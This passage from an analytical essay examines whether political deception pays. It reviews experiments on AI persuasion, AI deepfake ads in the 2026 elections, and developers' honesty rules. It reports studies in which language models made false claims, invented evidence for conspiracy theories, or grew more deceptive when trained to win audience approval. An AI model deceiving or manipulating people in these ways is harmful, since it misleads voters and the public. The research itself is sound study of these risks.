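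The real videos worked as well as the fakes, so these results don't show that deception gave an advantage. A campaign that hired a real speaker to make the same argument would have gained as much without deceiving anyone. Campaigns are more likely to fabricate footage when no real footage shows what they want, such as an opponent admitting to a crime. Researchers would have to compare the fake confession with the best honest attack on the same opponent to measure g in that case.

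The sample was also too small to rule out a modest difference. If half the participants saw a real video, half saw a fake one, and three in ten changed their vote, chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points between the groups, so a real difference of four points could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Whether persuasive claims need to be true

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, make persuasion easier to study because researchers can give a model different instructions and have it talk to thousands of people. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Harris or Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages moved support by two or three points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later.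 PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* puts the shift among Americans at nearly four points, after conversations of about six minutes.

Although the researchers had told the models to stick to the facts, models promoting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, also in Canada and Poland. This doesn't show whether inaccuracy helped, because the two sides were promoting different candidates. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that when Lin's team told a model to use no factual claims, it became much less persuasive. The models therefore needed factual claims to persuade as well as they did, but perhaps those claims didn't have to be false.

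In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims. The most effective instruction, to provide a lot of information, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible.

More persuasive models were usually less accurate. When told to use information, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The table shows the effects of other changes to the models or their instructions.

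| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| A second model picks the reply it expects to persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier conversations that had persuaded people | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a model to make information up | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

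*Percentage points, from the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The second and third rows are for open models that the researchers trained for conversation.*

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that false claims could be a cause of the extra persuasion or just a byproduct. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones and start adding false ones. If the number of claims impresses people, the false ones help only by adding to the total, and true ones would have worked as well.

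The last row of the table is some evidence that they are a byproduct, because the model told to make things up was no more persuasive. But its accuracy was only 2.5 points lower, or one more false claim in every 40, which is too small a change to show much about lying. This comparison therefore can't establish the statement in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that AIs are "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". Better evidence is that, across all the conditions, false claims were not associated with more persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

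We can use the same data to estimate roughly how much persuasion a model would lose by leaving out its false claims. Under the most persuasive conditions, models moved opinions by 15.9 points and made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Dropping the false claims without replacing them would therefore reduce the effect by about two points, and replacing them with true ones might not reduce it at all. This assumes that making more claims causes the extra persuasion, and that true and false claims are equally persuasive.

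### Limiting a model to accurate claims

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the effect of honesty more directly. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. Almost all the theories were false.

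The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
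| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

*Belief in points out of 100, from the experiments by Costello and colleagues.*

The accuracy rule cut the persuasive effect of a model promoting a conspiracy theory from 11.9 points to 4.6. For a model arguing against one, the effect fell only from 12.9 to 11.0, and the difference was not significant. How much persuasiveness a model lost by being accurate therefore depended on whether its position was true. Under the accuracy rule, the model arguing against a conspiracy theory was also nearly as persuasive as the standard model promoting one with false claims (11.0 points versus 11.9).

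In about 15% of conversations, the model assigned to promote the theory did not argue for it, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Those conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. Of the 7.3 points it lost overall, about three therefore came from conversations where it didn't argue for the theory and about four from weaker arguments. These figures are approximate because the researchers recruited people separately for each experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

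The remaining 4.6 points may not have been honest gains. Costello and colleagues think the model misled people with true facts, by emphasizing suggestive ones and leaving out context. David Rand, who worked on this study and both of the earlier AI studies, said in a release carried by AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A party that has promised not to deceive would have to give up those points too. For someone promoting a false theory, g would then be all 11.9 points, and perhaps more if an honest discussion led people to doubt the theory.

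This also makes it harder to say how much the false statements contributed. With the standard model, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as the average. Perhaps those conversations persuaded people mostly through the selection of facts. But nobody assigned conversations to be accurate, and some theories may be easier to support with real facts.

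The fourth experiment used four of the most advanced models available at the time, and gave them permission to invent evidence.

| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theories. Of the three models that usually complied, the one that lied least was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to conclude that lying makes a model less persuasive, especially as they differ in many other ways, but the figures give no evidence that lying more makes it more persuasive.

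In the first three experiments, participants then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims. After the standard model had promoted a theory, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about three points below its starting level. A deceiver whose rival can reach the same people in time may therefore gain nothing. But the corrections came immediately and participants had to read them, conditions that most campaigns cannot arrange.

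### Training models to win

The language models in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) deceived without being told to. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

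The audience consisted of 20 fictional people with different life stories, all played by another model, GPT-4o-mini. The model in training wrote two versions of each message, and every member of the audience commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then used two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. It did so by minimizing

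L₁ = −E[log π(m* | a)],

where a is the original description, m* is the preferred message together with the reasoning behind it, and π is the probability the model gives to writing that message. With text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments, t₁ to t₂₀, by minimizing

L₂ = L₁ − E[log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)].

The second method was meant to teach the model why a message had won. Neither formula explicitly rewards or penalizes honesty, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

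El and Zou had each trained model compete against its untrained version. They also had GPT-4o compare the messages with the original descriptions and flag misrepresentation or disinformation. One trained model, for example, described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone.

| Task and model | Training method | Win rate against untrained version | Flagged messages, before and after | Relative change |
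|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | +57% |
| Sales, Qwen | Text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | +40% |
| Sales, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | Text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14% |
| Elections, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22% |
| Elections, Qwen | Text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | +27% |
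| Elections, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Elections, Llama | Text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26% |
| Social media, Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | +139% |
| Social media, Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | +189% |
| Social media, Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | −15% |
| Social media, Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | −29% |

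*Results from El and Zou. Flagged messages are those with misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (elections and social media).*

The relative changes look more dramatic than the absolute ones. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation was an increase from about nine misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 15.

The paper's summary can also mislead because it pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training method. The method that gained Llama 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by only 6%. Similarly, the summary pairs Llama's gain in elections with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The gains are also win rates against an untrained model, not sales or votes. El and Zou checked one of these gains with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to its win rate with the simulated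 audience.

El and Zou conclude that training models for competitive success makes them less honest, which is different from concluding that dishonesty made them successful. Their conclusion has a fair amount of support, since flagged messages became more common in 10 of the 12 rows. The effect was less reliable when they repeated the experiments with an audience described only by traits such as age, sex and income. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but the average change in election disinformation was zero.

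The evidence that deception caused the gains is much weaker. Llama became more successful on social media while spreading less disinformation, and Qwen misrepresented products more often while selling hardly any better. With text feedback, Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, although only 2.6% of its pitches were misleading. Even if all of those pitches won only because they were misleading, they would explain less than half of the gain. In elections, the share of flagged messages was larger than the gain, so the same calculation can't rule out deception as the cause.

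If deception is mostly a byproduct, a party can break its promise without meaning to, just by training a model on what voters like. It could also remove the false claims without lowering its win rate much. To measure the loss, someone would have to train a model for success while penalizing deception, and compare its win rate with those in the table. El and Zou suggest this kind of training as future work.

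### From opinions to victories

These experiments mostly measure opinions, whereas g is a change in the chance of winning. In a close race, a tiny change in votes can make a considerable difference to that chance. Suppose a candidate expects a share s of the vote, and that the result is uncertain by a standard deviation of three points. Her chance of winning is

P(win) = Φ((s − 50)/3),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 50% of the vote she has an even chance. If deception adds just 0.3 points to her share, her chance rises to 54%, which is the g of four points in the two-candidate example. If she expected only 45% of the vote, the same 0.3 points would raise her chance by about one point.

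In the conspiracy experiments, the standard model raised belief by 7.3 points more than the one restricted to accurate claims. If persuasion about candidates worked the same way, and each point of opinion added a point of vote share, a deceptive chatbot could add 0.3 points by reaching only about 4% of voters. A g of four points is therefore quite possible in a close race, at least for a candidate whose case is weak.

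Reaching even 4% of voters may be difficult, though. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whose conversations averaged nine minutes, and doubt many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI. Participants in the experiments by Lin's team knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and heard only one side while talking to it. The effects may be much smaller in ordinary life. The finding in the title of *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) comes from a field experiment. If AI persuasion barely changes people's views outside the laboratory, deceptive AI persuasion is unlikely to gain much over the honest kind.

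But an effect too small to show up in an experiment could still decide a close election. To reliably detect a difference of 0.3 percentage points in how two groups voted, researchers would need more than 400,000 people in each group.

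## Whether audiences punish deceivers

Whether a four-point gain makes deception worthwhile also depends on the detection rate, q, and the reputational loss, r. Researchers can study r fairly easily by telling people about a deception and asking what they now think of the party behind it.

### What Americans say about deceptive AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies with more than 7,600 Americans, run between April and June 2024. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis methods before collecting data, so they couldn't choose the analysis that gave the most striking result.

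In the first study, 1,199 people chosen to resemble the American electorate each saw descriptions of nine out of 15 ways campaigns use AI. They rated how worrying each use was and whether it violated the norms of campaigning. Five of the 15 uses were deceptive, and the others helped campaigns reach voters or do internal work.

| Use of AI | Worried | Saw a norm violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots support on social media | 76% | 70% |
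| Deepfakes attacking an opponent | 72% | 68% |
| Deceptive robocalls | 69% | 64% |
| Automating interactions | 68% | 64% |
| Transcription | 54% | 53% |
| Allocating resources | 50% | 48% |

*Share of answers above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, for six of the 15 uses in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues.*

Most people objected to the deceptive uses, but most also thought using AI for transcription broke campaign norms. The gap between transcription and deepfakes was only 15 percentage points. Some of the apparent disapproval of deception is therefore probably a dislike of AI in politics.

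The second study was an experiment with 1,985 people. Some read about campaigns using AI to deceive, some about AI in voter outreach, some about AI in internal operations, and the rest read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried than the other groups and more likely to see a violation of norms. But they did not rate the parties significantly lower and were no less likely to consider elections fair.

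### Voters who disapprove and stay

The third study tested directly for a penalty. Jungherr and colleagues recruited 4,451 people, divided almost equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. A third of each group read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, a third read about the same behavior by Republican candidates, and a third read nothing.

Democrats and Republicans both recognized that their own party's deception violated a norm, yet they rated the party no lower than did people who had read nothing about the deception. Independents did not lower their ratings of either party. Equivalence tests, which check whether any change is too small to matter, showed no substantial shift in any group.

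The participants knew what had happened and which party was responsible, so a low detection rate can't explain why they didn't punish it. Independents are especially important because they have no party to protect.

However, the experiment measured how people felt about a whole party. A lifelong Democrat is unlikely to change her mind about the Democrats because a few of their candidates published deepfakes, but she might stop supporting one of those candidates. Participants also read just one short description, and read it only once. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure to vivid fakes, along with news coverage and conversations about them, could have a bigger effect, and that voters in less polarized countries may react differently.

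Reading about deception did affect participants' support for stopping AI. In the second study, 38% of those who read about deceptive campaigns supported a complete stop to the development and use of AI, compared with 29% of those who read nothing. In the third, reading about deception made Democrats more likely to support a stop, whichever party was responsible.

A ban on AI would hurt an honest campaign that uses AI to transcribe speeches as much as one that uses it to fake them. This resembles Tirole's model of shared reputations, in which buyers who can't tell sellers apart distrust all of them. Jungherr and colleagues add that strong public support for a policy often fails to produce a law, as with gun control in the United States, so the deceiver may escape even this shared penalty.

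### How small a penalty would be enough

The condition for keeping a promise, g ≤ δqr/(1 − δ), tells us how large r has to be. Suppose that a lie gains four points, that voters detect half of all lies, and that the party has a δ of 0.81, like the one that fights an election every four years. The party does at least as well by staying honest if

r ≥ 4 × (1 − 0.81)/(0.81 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9 points.

The 1.9-point fall is in the party's chance of winning. In the earlier model of a close race, 0.3 points of vote share were worth four points of winning chance, so a loss of about 0.14 points of vote share would produce that fall. A party would therefore have enough reason not to lie if it expected lying to lose it one in every 700 votes cast in every later election.

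If voters punished the party only at the next election, r would have to be about 9.9 points. That corresponds to 0.75 points of vote share, or one vote in 133.

Each group in the third study by Jungherr and colleagues had about 490 people, but researchers would need about two million in each to reliably detect a difference of 0.14 points in how two groups voted. The experiment is good evidence that voters do not desert deceptive parties in large numbers, but a smaller penalty that it could not detect might still deter those parties.

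Campaigns can't measure such a small penalty either, so whether it deters them depends on what they believe about it. Someone may be able to change that belief.

### Fact-checkers as a deterrent

For *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a randomly chosen group of state legislators in nine American states in the months before the November 2012 election. The letters warned that legislators risked their reputations and chances of re-election if fact-checkers caught them making questionable statements. Legislators who received the letters were substantially less likely to get a negative rating from fact-checkers or to have their accuracy questioned in public.

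Fact-checkers rated few state legislators, so the result depends on a small number of cases. Still, it suggests that politicians behave as though qr is above zero, at least when someone reminds them of it. The letters made the threat more vivid but did not make voters any harsher, and legislators who later found that voters didn't care might go back to their old habits.

Two experiments on well-known candidates suggest that many voters don't care much when candidates mislead them. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues showed Americans fact-checks of claims Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. These made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but had no measurable effect on how they felt about him. Barrera, Guriev and colleagues found much the same in France during the 2017 presidential campaign (*Facts, Alternative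 Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics*, 2020). Correcting Marine Le Pen's misleading claims about refugees improved voters' knowledge but did not reduce support for her.

The findings about legislators and presidential candidates can both be right. By 2016 most Americans had a firm opinion of Trump, and they learned little about him from one more false claim. A voter who knows nothing about her state legislator may hear about him only because a fact-checker called him a liar. The penalty for one exposed lie could therefore be larger in obscure races, where fewer people check what candidates say.

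Fear of fact-checkers could also help an honest candidate by making an obscure rival more careful. It would probably help her less against a famous rival, whose supporters may accept that he was wrong and vote for him anyway.

### A label that lowers trust

Voters may punish a campaign for admitting that it used AI, whether or not it deceived them. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants tested this with a mock ad for a mayoral candidate, as Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports. One version contained no AI-generated material, while the other used the same script with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions for the candidate. Each viewer saw one version, with or without the words "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and recorded their reactions moment to moment.

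Approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the AI label appeared. Viewers paid closer attention and became more skeptical, even when the ad contained no AI material. The label reduced trust more among people less familiar with AI. It measurably lowered trust when printed in large type, but many viewers didn't notice it in small type.

These results give campaigns a perverse incentive to hide their use of AI, because a campaign that discloses it prominently loses trust immediately, while one that hides it loses trust only if someone finds out. StubHub had a similar problem with honest pricing.

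The wording may also mislead viewers about a candidate who has promised honesty. If she used AI only to remove background noise, viewers who read that the ad was "manipulated or generated" may conclude that her voice is fake. She could describe what she did more precisely, but the study tested only the most generic wording that state laws required. The consultants' association has an interest in the result, since its members make campaign ads and have to follow those laws. The study measured reactions to an ad, and viewers who distrust an ad may still vote for the candidate.

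### One-sided restraint in 2026

The American midterm elections of November 2026 came closest to a real test of one-sided restraint. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90% of the AI-generated ads. Spending on such ads was more than 3,000 times as high as in the 2024 elections, which implies a 2024 total of less than about $62,000.

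The imbalance grew during the year. In the spring, Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* described the first 33 ads its researchers had found. Conservative or Republican sponsors accounted for 70% of them and liberal or Democratic sponsors for 18%. By September the shares were 80% and 11%. Campaigns also became less open about using AI. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) gives the project's October count, and *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports how many of the videos carried no disclosure.

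| Counted by | AI ads identified | Spending on them | Without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 52% |
| 4 September | 164 | Almost $80 million | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | More than 70% |

The Democrats did not abstain completely. Their share of the ads fell between May and September, but the number of their ads rose from about six to about 18. By September, the Wesleyan Media Project attributed 14% of the spending, or roughly $11 million, to pro-Democratic sponsors.

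Democrats may also have held back for reasons other than honesty. In April, Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Democrats, with few exceptions, had not used AI in ads, and that many Democratic operatives were wary of the privacy risks and worried about their own jobs. Someone who avoids AI for those reasons may still be willing to mislead voters by other means, and may start using AI once the worries fade.

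Some Democrats did object to deception itself. According to Solender, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia called deepfake ads a slippery slope toward destroying truth in political debate, after a Republican group ran several showing him getting beauty treatments. James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, told NBC that he had tried to ban political deepfakes as a state legislator. A ban would have bound both sides, so someone could support it and still think that parties should give up deception only together.

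### Texas and other defeats

Talarico's race attracted many AI ads. In the spring, the group Citizens for Sanity posted six that mocked him. PolitiFact describes one in which a lifelike Talarico appears to say that Jesus was a radical feminist. In the autumn, the campaign of his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, released an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico defaces a Bible with a crayon and says that "God was non-binary".

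Talarico won on 3 November. He is the first Democrat Texans have elected to the Senate since 1988, according to Cobler (2026) in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*. He won by about 12 points, or more than a million votes, although Republicans spent more than $413 million on the race, according to Henderson (2026) in *Texas Senate Race*.

Other campaigns that used AI against their opponents also lost. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes two from November 2025. Andrew Cuomo, a New York City mayoral candidate, briefly posted a deepfake ad that attacked Zohran Mamdani with racist stereotypes. In Virginia, John Reid debated an AI-generated version of Ghazala Hashmi, his opponent for lieutenant governor, because she had declined to debate him. The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political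 ads is upon us* describes a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, in which three men published AI clips of their three female opponents saying outrageous things. *Hungary’s 2026 Election* (Krekó, Demény and colleagues) reports that Hungary's ruling Fidesz party used AI-generated content extensively before the April 2026 election.

| Contest | Who used AI against an opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
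| New York City mayor, 2025 | Andrew Cuomo | Lost to Zohran Mamdani |
| Virginia lieutenant governor, 2025 | John Reid | Lost to Ghazala Hashmi |
| Ohio school board, 2025 | Three Republican-backed candidates | Lost to three Democratic-backed candidates |
| Hungarian parliament, 2026 | Fidesz | Lost its majority to the opposition |
| US Senate, Texas, 2026 | Ken Paxton and outside groups | Lost to James Talarico by about 12 points |

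These five losses are poor evidence that voters punished the candidates for using AI material, because candidates who are already behind have more reason to try something risky. If the AI material made no difference, all five would have lost about 3% of the time if each had started with an even chance (0.5⁵), but 17% of the time if each had only a 30% chance of winning (0.7⁵). Journalists may also be more likely to retell a story in which the deepfake's author lost.

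### Why Talarico's victory doesn't settle the question

Without the AI ads, Talarico might have won by 15 points, which would mean the ads helped Paxton, or by nine, which would mean they hurt him. The final margin doesn't show which is true, because nobody knows how Texans would have voted without the ads.

Talarico also benefited from his appeal to churchgoers and to moderate Republicans uneasy about Paxton's scandals, according to Radcliffe (2026) in *James Talarico beats Ken Paxton in Texas Democratic breakthrough*. The state had been changing too. In 2018 the Democrat Beto O'Rourke lost a Senate race there by only 2.6 points. Talarico's margin was nearly 15 points better than O'Rourke's, a shift much too large to attribute to a backlash against a few ads without strong evidence.

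The national mood favored his party as well. Months before the vote, when campaigns had not yet released most of the year's AI ads, The Express Tribune (2026) carried a report that Democrats seemed well positioned to win the House of Representatives. A party that is already gaining ground will win many races whether or not its opponents deceive.

Voters who disliked the ads may not have blamed Paxton for them. In the three weeks after Labor Day, he spent almost nothing on his own advertising, while outside groups accounted for 82.5% of ad spending in the race, according to Wesleyan Media Project (2026). Suppose 40% of voters learn that an ad is fabricated, and half of those blame the candidate it was meant to help. His q is then only 20%. With g and r both at four points, he would need a δ of at least 0.83 to have a reason to stop the ad, even if he controlled the group that made it.

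Many of the ads may also have deceived few people. In Pennsylvania, an AI-generated version of Governor Josh Shapiro told viewers that AI had made the ad. A Michigan ad showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed in a fabricated family photo but disclosed its use of AI in writing and aloud. In New York, a Republican ad featured a Tooth Fairy who couldn't afford to leave money for children. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) describes cartoonish ads for a Los Angeles mayoral candidate that worked more like memes than deepfakes.

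A label doesn't always prevent deception. In autumn 2025, Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, released a fake video in which Ossoff says he has only seen a farm on Instagram. A small disclaimer on the screen marked it as a spoof (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). If viewers overlook small print as often as they did in the consultants' experiment, some presumably thought Ossoff had said it.

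Counts of AI ads leave out deception that doesn't use AI. One of Talarico's closing ads said that a woman had received a five-year prison sentence for illegal voting because of Paxton's "crackdown on voters of color", but omitted details of her case. A voter might reasonably consider that a misleading selection of truths, so the race was not a simple contest between an honest candidate and a deceptive one.

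Spending figures are also a misleading guide to how much AI mattered. Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026) quotes CNBC's total for the 2025-26 elections, and AI ads account for only about 1.6% of it. Republicans also outspent Democrats on ads for the first time in over a decade. The rest of their advertising may have made up for any harm from their AI ads, and any benefit from the AI ads would be hard to separate from the effect of spending more.

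Finally, viewers may dislike how AI ads look. *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that consumers were more likely to prefer ads made by people. Democrats who avoided AI could have benefited from that preference without any voter rewarding them for honesty.

### An experiment that could measure the penalty

Researchers could not ethically publish fake videos of candidates as an experiment. But campaigns already publish them, so researchers could randomize which people learn that the videos are fake.

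Suppose an outside group runs a fabricated video of a candidate three weeks before an election. Researchers randomly assign the state's precincts to three groups. Every household in the first group receives a letter that says the video is fake and identifies who paid for it and which candidate it supports. Households in the second group receive a letter that corrects the video without saying who was behind it, and those in the third receive a letter explaining how to cast a ballot. Precincts report their results separately, so the researchers can compare actual votes without asking anyone how they voted.

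Comparing the two letters about the video would show how much voters punish a deceiver once they know who it is. Comparing the unsigned correction with the letter about voting would show how much the deceiver had gained from the video, if the correction undid the video's effect. A telephone survey in the precincts that got no correction could estimate q by asking whether people knew the video was fake and whom they blamed.

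To find out whether the penalty lasts, the researchers would have to follow the same precincts through the next election or two without sending more letters.

The experiment would have to be large. If the change in a party's vote share from one election to the next typically varies by four points between precincts, researchers would need about 1,000 precincts in each group to reliably detect a penalty of half a point. But a penalty of 0.14 points could be enough to deter a patient party, and to detect one that small, researchers would probably have to combine several states and elections.

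Researchers would also need to separate dislike of deception from dislike of AI. They could run a survey experiment with an accurate mock ad and a deceptive one, each in a version made by AI and a version made by a film crew. If people punished both deceptive versions equally, the penalty would be for deception. If they punished both AI versions equally, including the accurate one, a promise not to deceive would do little to protect a campaign that uses AI.

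In the variation that matters most for unilateral commitments, half of the letters that name the deceiver could also say, where true, that his opponent has promised not to fabricate footage. If these letters moved more votes to her than the other half did, voters would be rewarding the promise itself as well as punishing the deception. Because the letters could affect who wins, the researchers would have to treat deceptive ads from every party the same way and announce their rules before the campaign began.

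## What AI developers promise about persuasion

A candidate promises honesty for her own campaign, but an AI developer has to promise it on behalf of a model that holds millions of conversations its staff will never read. The promise could cover what the model tells its users, what customers use it to tell other people, or what the company itself tells lawmakers and voters. Developers have written a lot about their models' honesty with users, less about persuasion by their customers, and very little about their own persuasion.

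### The rules that developers publish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026 and uses it in training. Under it, Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive" anyone it interacts with. The rule covers white lies and false impressions created with technically true statements or selective framing, so it would forbid Claude from tricking a user with something like the Vance clip. Claude should also avoid influencing people in ways it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about. Anthropic describes honesty as close to an absolute limit, though it isn't one of the constitution's absolute limits. The honesty rule has no exception for what other companies do.

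Anthropic's honesty standard for Claude applies to what Claude sincerely asserts. A user can still ask for a one-sided speech, because the user and Claude both understand that Claude isn't giving its own opinion. The speech's audience may not understand this, and Anthropic protects them through a separate usage policy that binds its customers. The policy banned all campaign and lobbying content until September 2025, when a revision narrowed the ban to uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes or target voters.

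On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the company's equivalent of the constitution, around five values (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). One is honesty and transparency, which means that the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*).

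The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec with the previous one and found the "red lines", OpenAI's most basic principles, unchanged (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). In the previous version, OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation (OpenAI 2025). Those words would cover a network of fake accounts, but perhaps not a single misleading speech.

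Most of the Model Spec's other rules are defaults that users and developers can change. In the February 2025 version, the rule against lying was one of these defaults. However, Mowshowitz noted at the time, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, that the ban on helping with targeted manipulation of political views was a platform rule, which customers' instructions could not override.

OpenAI gives developers so much freedom partly because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market". This is reasonable for restrictions that users notice. But competition would be a poor defense against deception, because customers who don't notice they are being deceived have no reason to leave, as in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example.

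OpenAI has been stricter than Anthropic on campaigning. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to policies that prohibit any use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. OpenAI's rules for the 2024 elections also banned chatbots that pretend to be real candidates.

In September 2025, Google added "harmful manipulation" to the dangers covered by its safety framework, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for this danger, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm would likely result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially.

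This threshold is based on what a model can do, and reaching it triggers safeguards and a formal review. It isn't a promise that the model will be honest, since a model could tell every user a small lie and stay far below it. Google's usage policy separately forbids customers from misleading people about democratic processes.

The license for Meta's Llama models forbids people to use them for deliberate deception, including disinformation and impersonation, but does not forbid campaigning. Meta has little chance of enforcing the ban because anyone can download the models and run them privately.

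In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, committed to releasing a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass, though its rate in ordinary use should be much lower because MASK is designed to provoke lies.

Chinese developers have less need to write such rules because the government has written some already. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to prevent false and harmful content and uphold "core socialist values". These rules apply equally to domestic rivals, but they can also require a model to omit politically sensitive facts. Outside China, many people use models that Chinese companies let anyone download. DeepSeek released one of these, R1, under the MIT license, which places no limits on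 persuasion.

| Developer | Model's own honesty | Customers' political persuasion | Role of rivals' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Should almost never lie or mislead | Allowed unless deceptive, disruptive or targeted at voters | None in the honesty rule |
| OpenAI | Should be truthful, though most rules are defaults | Campaigning and lobbying banned | None in the Model Spec's red lines |
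| Google | Threshold for dangerous manipulation | Misleading claims about democratic processes banned | Can make a risky model more acceptable |
| Meta | Not covered by the license | Deception banned, campaigning allowed | None |
| xAI | Dishonest in less than half of a test | Not covered by the test | None in the numerical limit |
| DeepSeek | Not covered by the license | No restriction | None |

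*Meta's row describes the license for Llama, xAI's its framework of August 2025, and DeepSeek's the license for R1.*

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. It dropped persuasion from the second version, in April 2025.

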